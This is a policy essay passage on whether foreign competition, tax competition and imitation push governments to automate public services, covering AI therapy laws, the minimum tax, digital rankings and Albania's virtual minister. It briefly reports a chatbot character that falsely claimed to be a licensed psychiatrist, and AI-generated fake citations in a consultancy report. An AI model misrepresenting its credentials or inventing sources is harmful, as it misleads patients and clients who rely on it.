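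California's governor vetoed a ban on 30 September 2026, calling it too broad, but invited a narrower version. The disagreement was mostly about access to care and how much AI output clinicians should have to review. These are domestic questions, and neighbouring states have answered them differently without an agreement between them.

Colorado's law took effect in August 2026. It lets AI take part in a therapeutic conversation only if the provider also takes part in real time, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI*. Wellness tools that do not diagnose or treat a disorder are exempt if they clearly disclose that they do not replace clinical care.

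States can also use older laws. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose platform lets users create chatbot characters, under its decades-old Medical Practice Act. One character, "Emilie", allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in Britain and Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number (National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist*, 2026). The character had logged about 45,500 interactions by mid-April, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations (Mondaq's *No AI Law, No Problem*). Florida sued OpenAI a month later under consumer protection law, alleging that the company promoted ChatGPT as able to diagnose illness (Mondaq's *Character Flaw*).

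Most of these measures target false claims. California's rules on who may use health care titles now also apply to AI developers, according to Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) find that bans on misrepresenting licensed services are a common theme in twelve states' laws on companion chatbots. Such rules do not stop a chatbot from explaining a blood test, though they may stop it from calling itself a doctor.

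### Law firms, prescriptions and tutors

A regulator can let AI into a profession without giving up control of it, as England's has done in law. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 and charged £2 plus tax for a first reminder letter. Its system needs the client's approval before each step and was not allowed to propose case law, which AI is prone to invent. Named solicitors remain responsible for the work. A company abroad could offer similar letters, but it would need authorisation to conduct its clients' court cases.

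Utah has gone further in medicine with a pilot, announced in January 2026, in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software can approve routine ones alone. The pilot excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse. Utah thus created a local exception to the rule that a person must prescribe, which no foreign supplier could have done. As of November 2026, Legal 500's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) still described such programmes as experiments, with licensed people accountable for the care.

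AI tutors seem to work best when someone controls how pupils use them. Pupils in Nigeria who used Microsoft's chatbot in after-school lessons for six weeks, with teachers guiding them, did clearly better in English than a comparison group. In a Turkish trial, pupils who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower in an exam taken without it than pupils who had practised without one. A version designed to give hints largely avoided this harm. The Nigerian lessons combined foreign software with local teachers, so importing a tutor did not require replacing them.

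Governments still decide which schools they fund and recognise. In December 2024, Arizona approved an online school built around AI lessons, but Pennsylvania rejected the same organisation's application a month later, calling its teaching model untested. The British government announced in January 2026 that it wanted AI tutoring tools in schools by the end of 2027, mainly to help poorer pupils. Families in all these places can buy a foreign AI tutor, but schools and governments decide whether software replaces a teacher during the school day.

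### Whether bans push people to foreign chatbots

Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* states the most obvious objection to such laws in its title. If a state blocks specialised therapy apps, some people will ask a general chatbot instead, possibly one run from a country the state cannot reach, and they may end up worse off. In an American trial of about 200 adults, published in 2025, symptoms fell by 51% on average among people with depression who used Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy. The result suggests that a strict ban could remove a useful tool while leaving riskier ones available, though it does not show that Therabot matches a human therapist, because the comparison group was on a waiting list and researchers monitored the conversations.

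It is unclear how many people would switch. Large companies often follow local rules because they have offices and customers to protect. When OpenAI introduced a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, it initially excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. Determined users can get around such limits, but many people will not try.

Besides controlling access, a state can decide what public money and regulated insurance pay for, as Colorado is doing with AI therapy, and which prescriptions, degrees and court representatives it recognises. It can do this without monitoring anyone's private conversations.

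Reimbursement matters much more to institutions than to individual users. Weekly therapy at $150 a session costs about $650 a month, so most people need insurance to afford it, whereas a chatbot subscription often costs about $20. Refusing to insure AI therapy will hardly deter someone who can pay $20, but it could deter a clinic from replacing its therapists with software, because the clinic could no longer bill insurers for therapy. The state can therefore keep humans in charge in clinics, schools and courts even if it cannot control the advice people seek at home.

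Private professionals still face competition from foreign chatbots that give free advice. Suppose a lawyer charges £200 an hour and a dispute takes eight hours to prepare and two hours in court, for a total of £2,000. A client who prepares the case with a chatbot pays only £400 for the hearing. If the country bans its own lawyers from using AI, they will still lose many of those eight hours of work to the chatbot. If it lets them use AI and they can check the preparation in two hours, they can offer the whole service for £800. Some clients will pay the extra £400 for a lawyer who is insured and can be sued. Foreign competition therefore pushes lawyers to let AI draft, but it does not force the country to let AI appear in court.

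Publicly funded services face less of this pressure. An English family doctor's practice gets most of its funding based on the number of patients on its list, so it loses little when one of them asks a chatbot about a cough. It may even welcome the reduced demand, unless the chatbot's answer worries the patient into booking an appointment.

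## Mobile capital and tax competition

Human judges, clerks and carers need salaries, and part of the money comes from taxes on companies that could invest elsewhere. Competition for capital could therefore affect a court or a benefits office that has no foreign rival of its own. The pressure would have to pass through five steps:

1. Companies can move investment or profits to another country.
2. Governments cut taxes on capital to keep them.
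3. Revenue falls.
4. Governments employ fewer people.
5. AI takes over the work those people did.

### What a tax cut costs

Suppose a country collects 2,500 in revenue, including 250 from a 25% tax on corporate profits of 1,000. If it cuts the rate to 20% and profits stay the same, it loses 50, or 2% of its revenue. Now suppose AI shifts income from wages to capital until profits reach 4,000, while total revenue is still 2,500 because taxes on wages bring in less. The same cut now costs the country 200, or 8% of its revenue.

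| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate profits | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Tax on them at 25% | 250 (10% of revenue) | 1,000 (40%) |
| Loss from a cut to 20% | 50 (2%) | 200 (8%) |
| Loss from a cut to 15% | 100 (4%) | 400 (16%) |

A government does not have to match every tax cut abroad. If it keeps its corporate rate at 25% while its rivals cut theirs to 20%, it loses only the tax on profits that leave, so it raises more than it would by matching them unless over a fifth of its tax base leaves. Ruud de Mooij and Sjef Ederveen compared 25 studies in 2003 and found that, on average, a tax rate one percentage point lower raised foreign direct investment by 3.3%. A five-point gap would then change foreign investment by about 17%, and foreign investors own only part of the tax base. Keeping its rate may therefore lose a government less revenue than matching the cut, although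 the country can also lose jobs, and companies can move reported profits more easily than factories.

AI could make capital more mobile. Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, suggests that production could move between countries more easily if it needed much less labour, so a country that taxed or regulated AI might drive production away. Kranz does not treat this as certain. A factory that needs no workers does not have to be near a workforce, but it still needs land and electricity and is hard to move once built, so countries would compete mostly for new factories.

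Lower corporate tax rates have not led to lower revenue so far. The average corporate tax rate in OECD countries fell from over 40% in the early 1980s to about 24%, but corporate tax revenue rose from a little over 2% of national income to more than 3%. Profits grew, and governments removed some deductions. Total tax revenue also rose, from about 30% of national income to about 34%. Tax competition seems to have had more effect on who pays than on how much governments collect.

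A country that did lose 200 in revenue could replace it by raising its consumption tax. If its households spend 5,000 a year, an increase of four percentage points would raise about that much. If voters refused and the government cut the whole 200 from a public payroll of 600, offices would lose a third of their staff budget, and many would have little choice but to automate. The choice between these is mostly domestic, as it is when the cost disease makes services more expensive.

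### Openness and the size of government

Rodrik (1998), in *Why do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?*, found that countries more exposed to trade had larger governments, among both rich and poor countries and on most measures of public spending. If mobile capital deprived governments of revenue, one would expect the most open economies to have the smallest governments.

Rodrik explains the larger governments of open economies as a form of insurance. A country that depends on a few exports can suddenly lose much of its income when their prices fall, and public spending provides some stability. In the working-paper version, Rodrik also tested openness in combination with direct measures of risk, such as how few products a country exports. The combination was associated with larger governments, while openness by itself no longer was, which supports the insurance explanation.

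The opposing view comes from the theory of tax competition, which economists formalised in the 1980s. Each government fears losing capital, so all of them set taxes on it too low and provide fewer services than their voters want. Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg also questioned Rodrik's explanation in 1998. Small countries trade more and have fewer people to share the fixed costs of a parliament or diplomatic service, so their size could explain both their trade and their large governments. Trade could also enlarge governments by letting them pass some of their costs to foreign customers through export prices.

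A later working paper, *On the Relationship between Trade Openness and Government Size* (2019), proposes that trade openness is associated with bigger government only in democracies with volatile export prices. Without democracy, people may want economic security but be unable to make the government pay for it.

These findings count against the idea that openness always shrinks the state. They are weaker evidence about mobile capital, because Rodrik studied exposure to trade, and a country can trade heavily while restricting investment flows. They also come from economies where governments could tax wages when capital was hard to tax.

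### The global minimum tax

Since 2024 many countries have applied a minimum tax of 15% to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a group earns 100 in a country that taxes it at 9%. The remaining 6 can be collected in three ways:

- The host country charges a domestic top-up tax.
- If it does not, the parent company's country charges the 6.
- If neither does, other countries where the group operates can charge it.

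The host gains little from its low rate, because the group pays 15% anyway. More than 60 countries had introduced the tax by August 2026, according to GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the two rules that let other countries collect tax that the host country does not, on the grounds that American law already taxes these groups' foreign profits sufficiently (Mayer Brown, 2026). On 5 January 2026, 147 countries and territories agreed to a package of guidance that puts the exemption into effect for financial years starting in 2026. Only the United States qualified at that point, according to the accounting network RSM (2026). The EU has confirmed that the package applies under its own rules (Fenwick, *What the OECD's Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals*,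 2026).

In the example, a German group still has to pay the missing 6 to someone. An American group now pays it only if the host country charges a domestic top-up tax, which American groups still owe despite their exemption (Mondaq 2026). A country without a top-up tax can therefore compete for American investment with a rate below 15%, and many of the leading AI companies are American. The American tax on foreign profits limits the benefit of a low rate, but the tax pools profits from different countries, so high taxes in one can offset low taxes in another.

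Governments can also compete in ways the minimum tax allows. Each year, the rules exempt profit equal to a share of a group's payroll and physical assets, eventually 5% of each. A data centre with equipment and buildings worth €10 billion would then shelter €500 million of annual profit from the top-up tax. The exemption favours countries that attract real investment over those that attract only paperwork, and a highly automated site can qualify with very few employees.

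The arrangement may change again. The law firm Skadden (2026) reports that the OECD has committed to finish a review of the American exemption by 2029. In September 2026 the participating countries published a method for reviewing each other's laws and promised more guidance on discriminatory taxes by the end of the year (Mondaq, *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework*, 2026).

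For the country in the table, a working 15% floor would limit the loss of corporate tax in the economy transformed by AI to 400, or 16% of revenue, which is still a lot. But countries can raise the floor without agreeing on anything about AI, and each could then decide whether to spend the money on human staff.

### Taxing an economy with little labour

Governments have so far been able to tax wages when they could not tax capital. *Tax Competition for Automation Capital* (Kato and Loebbing, 2023) models what happens to workers in this situation when automation improves. The governments in the model care more about workers' income than capital owners', and they need to raise a fixed amount of revenue.

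If capital cannot leave, the government taxes away its entire return and uses the money to reduce taxes on labour. Better automation raises the return, so the government can tax it more, and wages rise even though machines do more of the work. If capital can move between two equal countries, each government sets its tax at:

tax per unit of capital = δ × (3φ − 1) ÷ φ

Here φ is the weight the government gives to workers' income, between 0.5 and 1, and δ measures crowding costs, which rise as more capital enters a country, for example because infrastructure or computing capacity is limited. Because of these costs, not all the capital moves to the country with the lower tax. Even a government that cares only about workers (φ = 1) can charge a tax of no more than 2δ.

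The productivity of automation does not appear in this formula. When machines improve, total output rises, but neither government is willing to raise its capital tax, so capital owners keep the gains and wages fall. Larger countries can set somewhat higher capital taxes than small ones, but workers lose in both.

Kato and Loebbing's model supports the first two steps of the chain but not the third, because a tax on labour makes up any missing revenue. That becomes difficult if there is little labour income left to tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labour could raise:

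maximum revenue as a share of output = s ÷ (1 + εs)

In this formula, s is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly people reduce their work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and labour's share is 65%, the maximum is 49% of output. If labour's share falls to 10%, the maximum is 9.5%, below the 25% of output that American governments collect today.

Korinek and Lockwood propose to tax consumption instead. They calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all current American taxes. Government revenue would then depend less on mobile capital, because the government could still tax a company's sales to customers at home after it moved its servers abroad. They favour taxing AI services that households buy, but would mostly avoid taxing robots or computing hardware used in production, since that discourages investment.

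However, high consumption taxes encourage evasion, and rich owners can move abroad and spend their money there. Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant future in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest nearly everything they produce. Taxes on human consumption would then miss most of the economy. In their simplest model, the best policy is an annual tax on AI capital, set at the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. The model has no second country to which the capital could move. If one country charged 4% and another charged nothing, tax competition would return and be much more serious.

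Public ownership may be a partial answer. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments buy shares in AI companies through sovereign wealth funds. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. A country with such a fund receives part of the profits wherever the companies operate, although other governments can tax those profits first.

A country can have reasons to keep taxes on capital low even without foreign pressure. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) uses a model based on the American economy and finds that, after automation improves, the best long-run rates for a capital income tax and a robot tax are both zero, because these taxes reduce investment too much to justify the redistribution.

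The table's assumption that automation will enlarge the corporate tax base is also uncertain. *Automation and Taxation* (Hötte, Koutroumpis and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) examined 19 EU countries from 1995 to 2016. Before 2007, the spread of robots was associated with lower total tax revenue and lower income from both labour and capital. The relationship weakened after 2008. Industrial robots may be a poor guide to AI, but a government should not count on automation to raise enough tax revenue to cover its costs.

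### Permits, customs and courts

Investors compare more than taxes. A company also needs building permits, customs clearance and courts that enforce its contracts, so a slow government office can harm firms exposed to foreign competition even if the office itself has no foreign rival.

Competition for capital does not always push governments to loosen their rules. In Bertola's *Wedges* (2017), a theoretical model of labour market regulation, closer integration leads to looser rules in countries that capital leaves but stricter rules in countries that attract it. Foreigners own more of the capital in the countries that attract it, so voters there lose less when rules reduce its return. A country that attracts a lot of AI investment might similarly find it easier to restrict AI.

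The evidence that speed matters is strongest for customs. David Hummels and Georg Schaur estimated in 2013 that each day in transit is equivalent to a tariff of 0.6% to 2.1%. In Uruguay, Christian Volpe Martincus and colleagues found that a 10% increase in customs delays reduced exports by 3.8%. Software can help shorten delays. When Albania's customs service made more use of risk assessment to decide which imports to inspect, physical inspections fell sharply, goods cleared faster, and imports rose. But these studies measure the benefit of shorter delays, and more inspectors or fewer checks could also shorten them.

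The link with investment is less clear for rich countries. Adele Corcoran and Robert Gillanders compared foreign investment with the World Bank's former ranking of countries by ease of doing business. A better rank was associated with more investment in middle-income countries, mainly because of the part of the ranking that covered trade across borders. They found no significant relationship among OECD members.

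A rough calculation suggests that people can process permits fast enough to compete for investment. Suppose a factory costs €1 billion and will earn €100 million a year. A six-month wait for a permit costs the investor about €50 million. Twenty more examiners at €100,000 each would cost the government €2 million a year, and they could also handle many other applications. If they took two weeks to decide and a foreign office using AI took an hour, the extra wait would cost the investor about €4 million, or 0.4% of the cost of the factory. Few investors would choose a country for that reason alone. For a data centre, the wait for a grid connection is often longer than the wait for a permit.

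AI can also speed up permits without making the decision. Planning officers in Britain still decide applications, but in 2025 the country introduced Extract, a tool that turns old planning maps into digital data in about 40 seconds. The same job can take a planner an hour or two.

Investors seem to care more about reliability than about automation. In a 2017 World Bank survey of about 750 executives, more than 80% said political stability and the legal and regulatory environment were important to their investment decisions, while fewer than 60% said the same of low tax rates. The survey had no question about whether they preferred software to officials.

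The courts of Dubai's financial centre, Astana and Delaware compete for business more directly than almost any others, and so far they have competed mainly with human judges. To attract business, Dubai's financial centre set up English-language courts and recruited experienced judges from England and other common-law countries. Kazakhstan did much the same in Astana in 2018. More than 60% of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, partly because its specialist judges decide business cases quickly and explain their reasoning. Companies can also leave if they lose confidence in those judges, as Tesla did in 2024 after a Delaware judge cancelled its chief executive's pay package.

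That could change if companies came to trust AI rulings as more predictable. Governments would then face pressure to automate customs offices and commercial courts first, because investors depend on them. A foreign investor has little reason to care who decides a custody dispute or a disability claim, so a government could automate customs to please exporters and still keep people in charge of family courts and benefits offices.

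## How practices spread from companies to governments and between governments

A family court doesn't compete with foreign courts, but it may still adopt AI because local law firms have, or because a minister was impressed by its use in courts abroad. This kind of copying could spread AI to domains where there is no foreign competition. Whether a country is forced to copy others depends on what happens to countries that don't.

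### Why organisations grow alike

*The Iron Cage Revisited*, a 1983 paper by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field similar. The first is coercive, as when a government that funds hospitals demands accounts in a fixed format. The second is mimetic, as managers who don't know what works copy organisations that seem successful. The third is normative and comes from the professions, because managers who took the same courses tend to choose the same solutions. A practice can spread in these ways even if it doesn't work. DiMaggio and Powell expected early adopters to seek better results and later ones to seek legitimacy.

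Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker found this pattern in American cities that replaced political patronage with civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. At first, a city's own circumstances, such as the make-up of its population, helped predict whether it would adopt the rules. Later, those circumstances predicted very little, because by then people expected any proper city to have the rules.

Governments have copied business on a large scale before. From the 1980s, many introduced performance targets, internal markets and managers on contracts, reforms that the political scientist Christopher Hood named "new public management". Britain moved most of its civil servants into agencies run by chief executives. New Zealand put the heads of its departments on fixed-term contracts in 1988.

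The spread was very uneven. When Hood compared rich countries in 1995, Sweden, Britain, Australia and New Zealand were among the keenest reformers, while Germany and Japan had changed little. Germany and Japan were also among the world's most successful exporters, so competing with foreign manufacturers evidently did not require them to adopt companies' management practices in their ministries. The keen reformers did not clearly gain, either. In 2015, Hood and Ruth Dixon looked back over 30 years of British reforms and found that running costs had risen in real terms and that people complained more.

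AI may spread more easily than these reforms did, because an official can open a chatbot in a few seconds, while moving civil servants into agencies took years of planning.

### Five ways in from business

AI spreads with the least deliberate choice when it comes as part of office software. In January 2025 Google added its AI assistant to the business versions of its office package and raised the price, so customers got AI whether or not they had asked for it. That August, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to American federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, and Google asked 47 cents for a similar service. At these prices, an agency may find it harder to justify refusing AI than accepting it. When the discounts end, agencies whose staff have come to rely on the assistant will have a reason to pay full price.

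Contractors can bring AI into government work without telling the client. An Australian government department hired the consultancy Deloitte for A$440,000 to independently review the software that helps to penalise jobseekers who miss appointments. In 2025 Deloitte repaid part of the fee because its report cited works that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte then disclosed that it had used generative AI for some of the work.

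Managers and engineers who move from business to government bring business practices with them. The US Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led in early 2025, placed people from technology companies in federal agencies. One of them wrote a program that used a language model to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for possible cancellation. ProPublica reported that the program read only the opening pages of each contract and sometimes got the contract's value badly wrong. Veterans Affairs said that staff reviewed the program's suggestions.

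A similar appointment in Germany has had slower effects. Karsten Wildberger ran an electronics retailer until he became minister for digital affairs and state modernisation in May 2025. *Digitalisierung in Deutschland* (Maier, 2026) describes the modernisation as dragging on, although Wildberger is pleased with its progress. The Left Party accuses him of cutting back employees' rights.

People in government have begun using chatbots without any vote in parliament, and some staff do so without asking anyone. In October 2025 two American federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to help produce court orders full of errors. An intern used ChatGPT in one court, a law clerk used Perplexity in the other, and both orders went out before the usual checks. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion.

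Citizens who get instant answers from a bank may expect the same from a tax office. The British government launched a mobile app for public services in July 2025, and in January 2026 it chose the AI company Anthropic to build an assistant for people looking for work. The United Arab Emirates already calls the people who use its services customers, and *UAE advances to fifth globally in UN E-Government Development Index* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, says that AI will improve their "customer experiences". But it is hard to tell how much public demand drives these changes. Denmark made online contact with the state compulsory, which it would not have needed to do if it were only meeting popular demand. The United Nations credited that rule with lifting the country from ninth to first in its 2018 ranking of digital governments, as Guay reported for Apolitical, a website for public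 servants.

A government can close most of these routes with ordinary measures. It can switch off the AI features in its software, make contractors disclose their use of AI, and hire more people to answer the phone. Unauthorised use by staff is harder to stop, since a clerk can paste a file into a chatbot on her own phone. Most of the AI use that enters government by these routes is drafting, although officials who work from an AI-generated list of contracts to cancel, as at Veterans Affairs, may never look at the contracts that aren't on it.

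### Four reasons to copy another government

Political scientists usually distinguish four mechanisms by which a policy spreads between governments. They differ in what a government loses if it stays out.

| Mechanism | Why a government copies | What researchers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The policy seems to work elsewhere | Successful policies spread and failures don't |
| Competition | Staying out would lose customers, capital or security | Copying among direct rivals |
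| Emulation | Others admire or expect the policy, with no evidence that it works and no loss from staying out | Copying of prominent countries, whatever their results |
| Coercion | A lender, an ally or a higher level of government demands it | Adoption soon after a loan, a treaty or a law |

The mechanisms are hard to tell apart because they all lead more and more countries to adopt the policy, so researchers compare who copies whom. Zachary Elkins, Andrew Guzman and Beth Simmons studied treaties that protect foreign investors and found that countries tended to sign them after their export competitors had, which suggests competition. Craig Volden found that American states tended to copy the children's health insurance programmes of states that had succeeded in covering more children, which suggests learning.

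If AI in public offices spreads mainly by imitation, a country that waits a few years may find that much of the pressure to adopt it has passed. Charles Shipan and Volden studied smoking restrictions in 675 American cities from 1975 to 2000. They measured imitation by whether a city followed its nearest larger neighbour, and found that this effect faded quickly, while the effect of learning from other cities lasted longer.

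Coercion occurs in digital government, mostly in mild forms. The EU's pandemic recovery fund required each member state to spend at least 20% of its share on digital projects. This was pressure from abroad, but the member states had agreed to it, and the rule did not require them to hand decisions to software.

A researcher could test whether competition drives the spread of AI in benefits offices by checking whether countries with similar exports copy each other more than they copy admired leaders such as Estonia. The earlier shift of public services online allows a cruder test. If governments have to keep up with the leaders, those that fall behind should suffer for it and catch up.

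### Denmark and Germany since 2003

The United Nations has ranked digital governments since the early 2000s. Its index is the unweighted average of three scores between 0 and 1, for online services, telecommunications and human capital, which covers education and digital skills (Infobae, *Cuáles son los 10 países que tienen el mayor nivel de desarrollo*, 2026). In 2024 Germany scored 0.924, 0.924 and 0.967, for an overall score of 0.938.

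Denmark ranked above Germany in all twelve editions from 2003 to 2024, according to UN DESA, the UN department that publishes the survey.

| Year | Denmark's rank | Germany's rank | Denmark's score | Germany's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 4 | 9 | 0.820 | 0.762 |
| 2008 | 2 | 22 | 0.913 | 0.714 |
| 2014 | 16 | 21 | 0.816 | 0.786 |
| 2018 | 1 | 12 | 0.915 | 0.877 |
| 2020 | 1 | 25 | 0.976 | 0.852 |
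| 2024 | 1 | 12 | 0.985 | 0.938 |

In the 2026 edition of the UN digital ranking, published in November, Denmark slipped to second place behind South Korea. Germany fell to 18th, two places behind Kazakhstan, according to DAZ's *Kasachstan im UN-Digitalranking vor Deutschland*.

Germany has therefore trailed Denmark for more than two decades without having to close the gap, which was 0.06 points in 2003 and 0.05 in 2024. It did try, with a 2017 law that required German authorities to offer their services online by the end of 2022. They missed the deadline by a wide margin, but no foreign office took over their work.

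Estonia is the more famous leader but a weaker comparison. It has had digital identity cards and X-Road, a system through which its authorities exchange data, since the early 2000s, according to the promotional agency Invest in Estonia. Yet Germany ranked above Estonia in six of the twelve editions, and Estonia first reached the top ten in 2020.

The index scores countries relative to the best performers, as bidt's *E-Government Development Index* notes, so a country's score can fall without its services getting worse. Germany's score for online services dropped from 0.93 in 2018 to 0.74 in 2020, though the services themselves probably didn't deteriorate that much. The overall score also includes telecommunications and human capital. Telecommunications accounted for about half of Germany's gap in 2024, and Germany scored slightly higher than Denmark on human capital.

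Other rankings order countries differently. Portugal came third in the OECD's 2025 digital government index, as reported by Biometric Update, but 49th in the UN table a year earlier. The OECD had no data for Germany.

The long gap shows that Germany did not have to match the leader, but not that a country could stand still, because almost all countries have moved in the same direction. Between 2024 and 2026 the world average score rose by 4.6%, and 28 countries moved up a group while seven moved down, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026). Some laggards catch up, as Poland did when it rose from 37th in 2024 to join the top class of 21 countries. Wealth probably explains much of the difference between countries, since the UN survey finds that income per head strongly influences the scores. The world's regions kept the same order from the survey's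 start until 2018, according to RCR Wireless, but Asia has since passed the Americas.

An office can also receive every application through a website and still have a person, rather than AI, decide each one. The UN survey says officials must keep responsibility for decisions, but none of the index's three parts is designed to measure whether they do.

### What the gap costs Germany

Germany has lost output by digitising its public administration slowly, although the lost output did not go to a rival state. The ifo Institute's *Bureaucracy in Germany Costs 146 Billion Euros a Year* (2024) estimates that German output would be €96 billion a year higher, or about €1,150 per resident, if public administration were as digital as Denmark's.

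The full study, the ifo Institute's *Entgangene Wirtschaftsleistung durch hohen Bürokratieaufwand*, uses World Bank data on how long companies need for building permits, property registration, tax returns and customs. It counts the largest 1% of yearly falls in this burden as major reforms, and compares growth in the 27 countries that had one with growth in countries that did not. Reform is associated with 4.6% more output per head. A surge in digital administration would add 2.7% even if the amount of bureaucracy stayed the same.

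These figures are probably too high. A government that sharply cuts paperwork often changes its taxes or labour laws at about the same time, and the method can't easily separate the effects. The Munich chamber of commerce, which wants less bureaucracy, commissioned the study. The World Bank stopped publishing its data in 2021 after finding irregularities in them.

Even at face value, a loss of 2.7% is bearable. If output per head grew by 1% a year, Germany would reach the same level of income just under three years later than it otherwise would. Most of the loss is growth that Germany misses, like the cheaper rides that taxi passengers miss under a national ban. Some of it could go directly to competitors, since the study mentions companies that invest abroad to escape bureaucracy. The underlying data cover only offices that deal with business, not family courts or benefits offices.

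### Rivalry in the eyes of leaders

Leaders may act on a rivalry even where it costs them nothing to stay out. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, argues that the more sharply a country's leaders perceive foreign competition over AI, the more they build up the state to support it. Wang adapts the sociologist Charles Tilly's theory that European rulers built tax offices and bureaucracies because they had to pay for wars. In Wang's version the process has three steps:

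1. Leaders come to see AI as vital to their country's security, wealth or standing.
2. They conclude that the state lacks the means to compete.
3. They expand its capacity to direct industry, raise money, provide research and training, and gather information.

Wang applied this to four countries, using speeches, strategies and new institutions since 2017. The United States sees China as a challenger to its dominance and has responded with export controls and large investments. France worries about depending on both countries, and President Macron announced a €109 billion investment plan in 2025. Singapore's leaders describe AI as a matter of survival for a small island without natural resources. Brazil has no serious regional rival and moved late. Its first AI strategy, in 2021, contained little about sovereignty, and critics dismissed it as a passive imitation of global trends. A 2024 plan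 linked AI to sovereignty for the first time and came with about $4 billion in funding.

The order of the four countries fits the theory, since Wang judges the build-up strongest in the United States and weakest in Brazil. But Wang deliberately chose countries that had all expanded their capacity, so the study includes no government that felt the rivalry and did not expand its capacity. Leaders who already want money for AI also have good reason to talk about foreign rivals, so the talk may be a result of the policy rather than its cause. The American total includes the $500 billion Stargate project, which is mainly promises by private companies.

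Most of this state-building goes into AI funding, chips and research institutes rather than the use of AI in public offices. Singapore is a partial exception because its strategies also call for AI in public services. The UN's 2024 ranking of digital administration, in UN DESA's *Country Data*, gives a rough check on whether rivalry also pushes governments to digitize their offices. Singapore ranked 3rd, the United States 19th, France 34th and Brazil 50th, so the country with the strongest sense of rivalry did not have the most digital administration. Brazil, where Wang finds the least rivalry, is one of the most eager users of AI in court because it has a huge backlog of cases.

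Still, perceived competition may well spread into administration, because leaders tend to talk about AI as one race, in which a chatbot in a pensions office counts as progress just as a chip factory does. The chatbot is also much easier to deliver. A minister can order her officials to use AI and announce the result within months, but she cannot create a world-class AI company by decree.

Some writers argue that states compete through their bureaucracies. In *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, McBride (2025) predicts that states which transform their administrations with AI and export the results will gain power and influence, and calls the transformation "inevitable". McBride works for the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments on technology. The argument is strongest for exports. India has persuaded many developing countries to adopt its digital identity and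 payment systems, and China sells technology for managing cities, so a country without such products may lose influence abroad. But that does not mean it has to automate its own benefits office. McBride also observes that the United States leads in AI without a clear vision of an AI-enabled bureaucracy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that leadership in AI depends on such a bureaucracy.

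League tables make countries visible rivals where little rivalry was apparent before. Germans lose nothing if Kazakhstan processes its permits faster, but Germany drops a place when Kazakhstan passes it in a ranking. WAM presented the Emirates' rise from 11th to 5th as a sign of "international competitiveness". In August 2026 the German broadcaster n-tv ran the headline *Deutschland im EU-Vergleich auf Rang 17 abgerutscht* ("Germany slips to 17th in EU comparison"). A press release on the same ranking, *EU-Digitalranking* (2026), explains that Germany had made progress but others were digitising faster. The ranking comes from Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, whose members sell the products and services used to digitise.

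Perceived competition can lead to as much automation as real competition, but a democracy loses less by opting out of it. A government that ignores a league table loses some prestige and may lose an argument in parliament. An international agreement might calm the fear of falling behind, but a government can also overcome it alone by asking exactly what its citizens would lose.

### Albania's virtual minister

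Prestige is also easier to win than customers, because an announcement may be enough. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a program called Diella as a minister and promised it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had been an assistant on the government's website since January, helping people find services and obtain official documents. The state's IT agency had built it with Microsoft.

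The title of minister gave Diella, Albania's AI system, no independent power. A presidential decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for the virtual minister. Officials said software would gradually take over parts of the tender process, but reports from the first months did not show Diella awarding any contracts.

Coercion and emulation both seem to have played a part in Albania's appointment of a virtual minister. Albania hopes to join the EU by 2030, and the EU expects candidates to fight corruption, but it has never asked them to appoint a virtual minister. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt a structure to look modern and proper without changing their daily work. Another possible example is Kazakhstan, whose sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a vote on its board in October 2025.

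Laws can be symbolic too. Pakistan passed an act on digital government in 2025 and rose 17 places in the UN ranking the next year. Arab News' *Pakistan jumps 17 places in UN digital public service delivery rankings* reports that the survey nevertheless warned against treating the law as proof that services had improved.

A symbolic adoption can be fairly harmless to human control, since the government gets publicity while officials keep making the decisions. It becomes more dangerous if the software is later given the role its title suggests. Whoever writes the criteria Diella would use to compare bids, and chooses the documents it would read, could favour a company without signing a contract. In December 2025 the head of the agency that built Diella was under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether tenders had been rigged.

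## Tax offices, police and regulators facing opponents who use AI

The workload of tax offices, police forces and courts depends on people outside them, some of whom try to evade, deceive or outpace officials. If those people use AI first, officials may have to use it too, even if no other state competes with them. A tax office can't ignore tax cheats the way a government can ignore an international league table. The pressure can also come from abroad. A fraudster in Myanmar, for example, can call a pensioner in Ohio, and the Ohio police have no power to arrest him in Myanmar.

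### An office with three times as many filings

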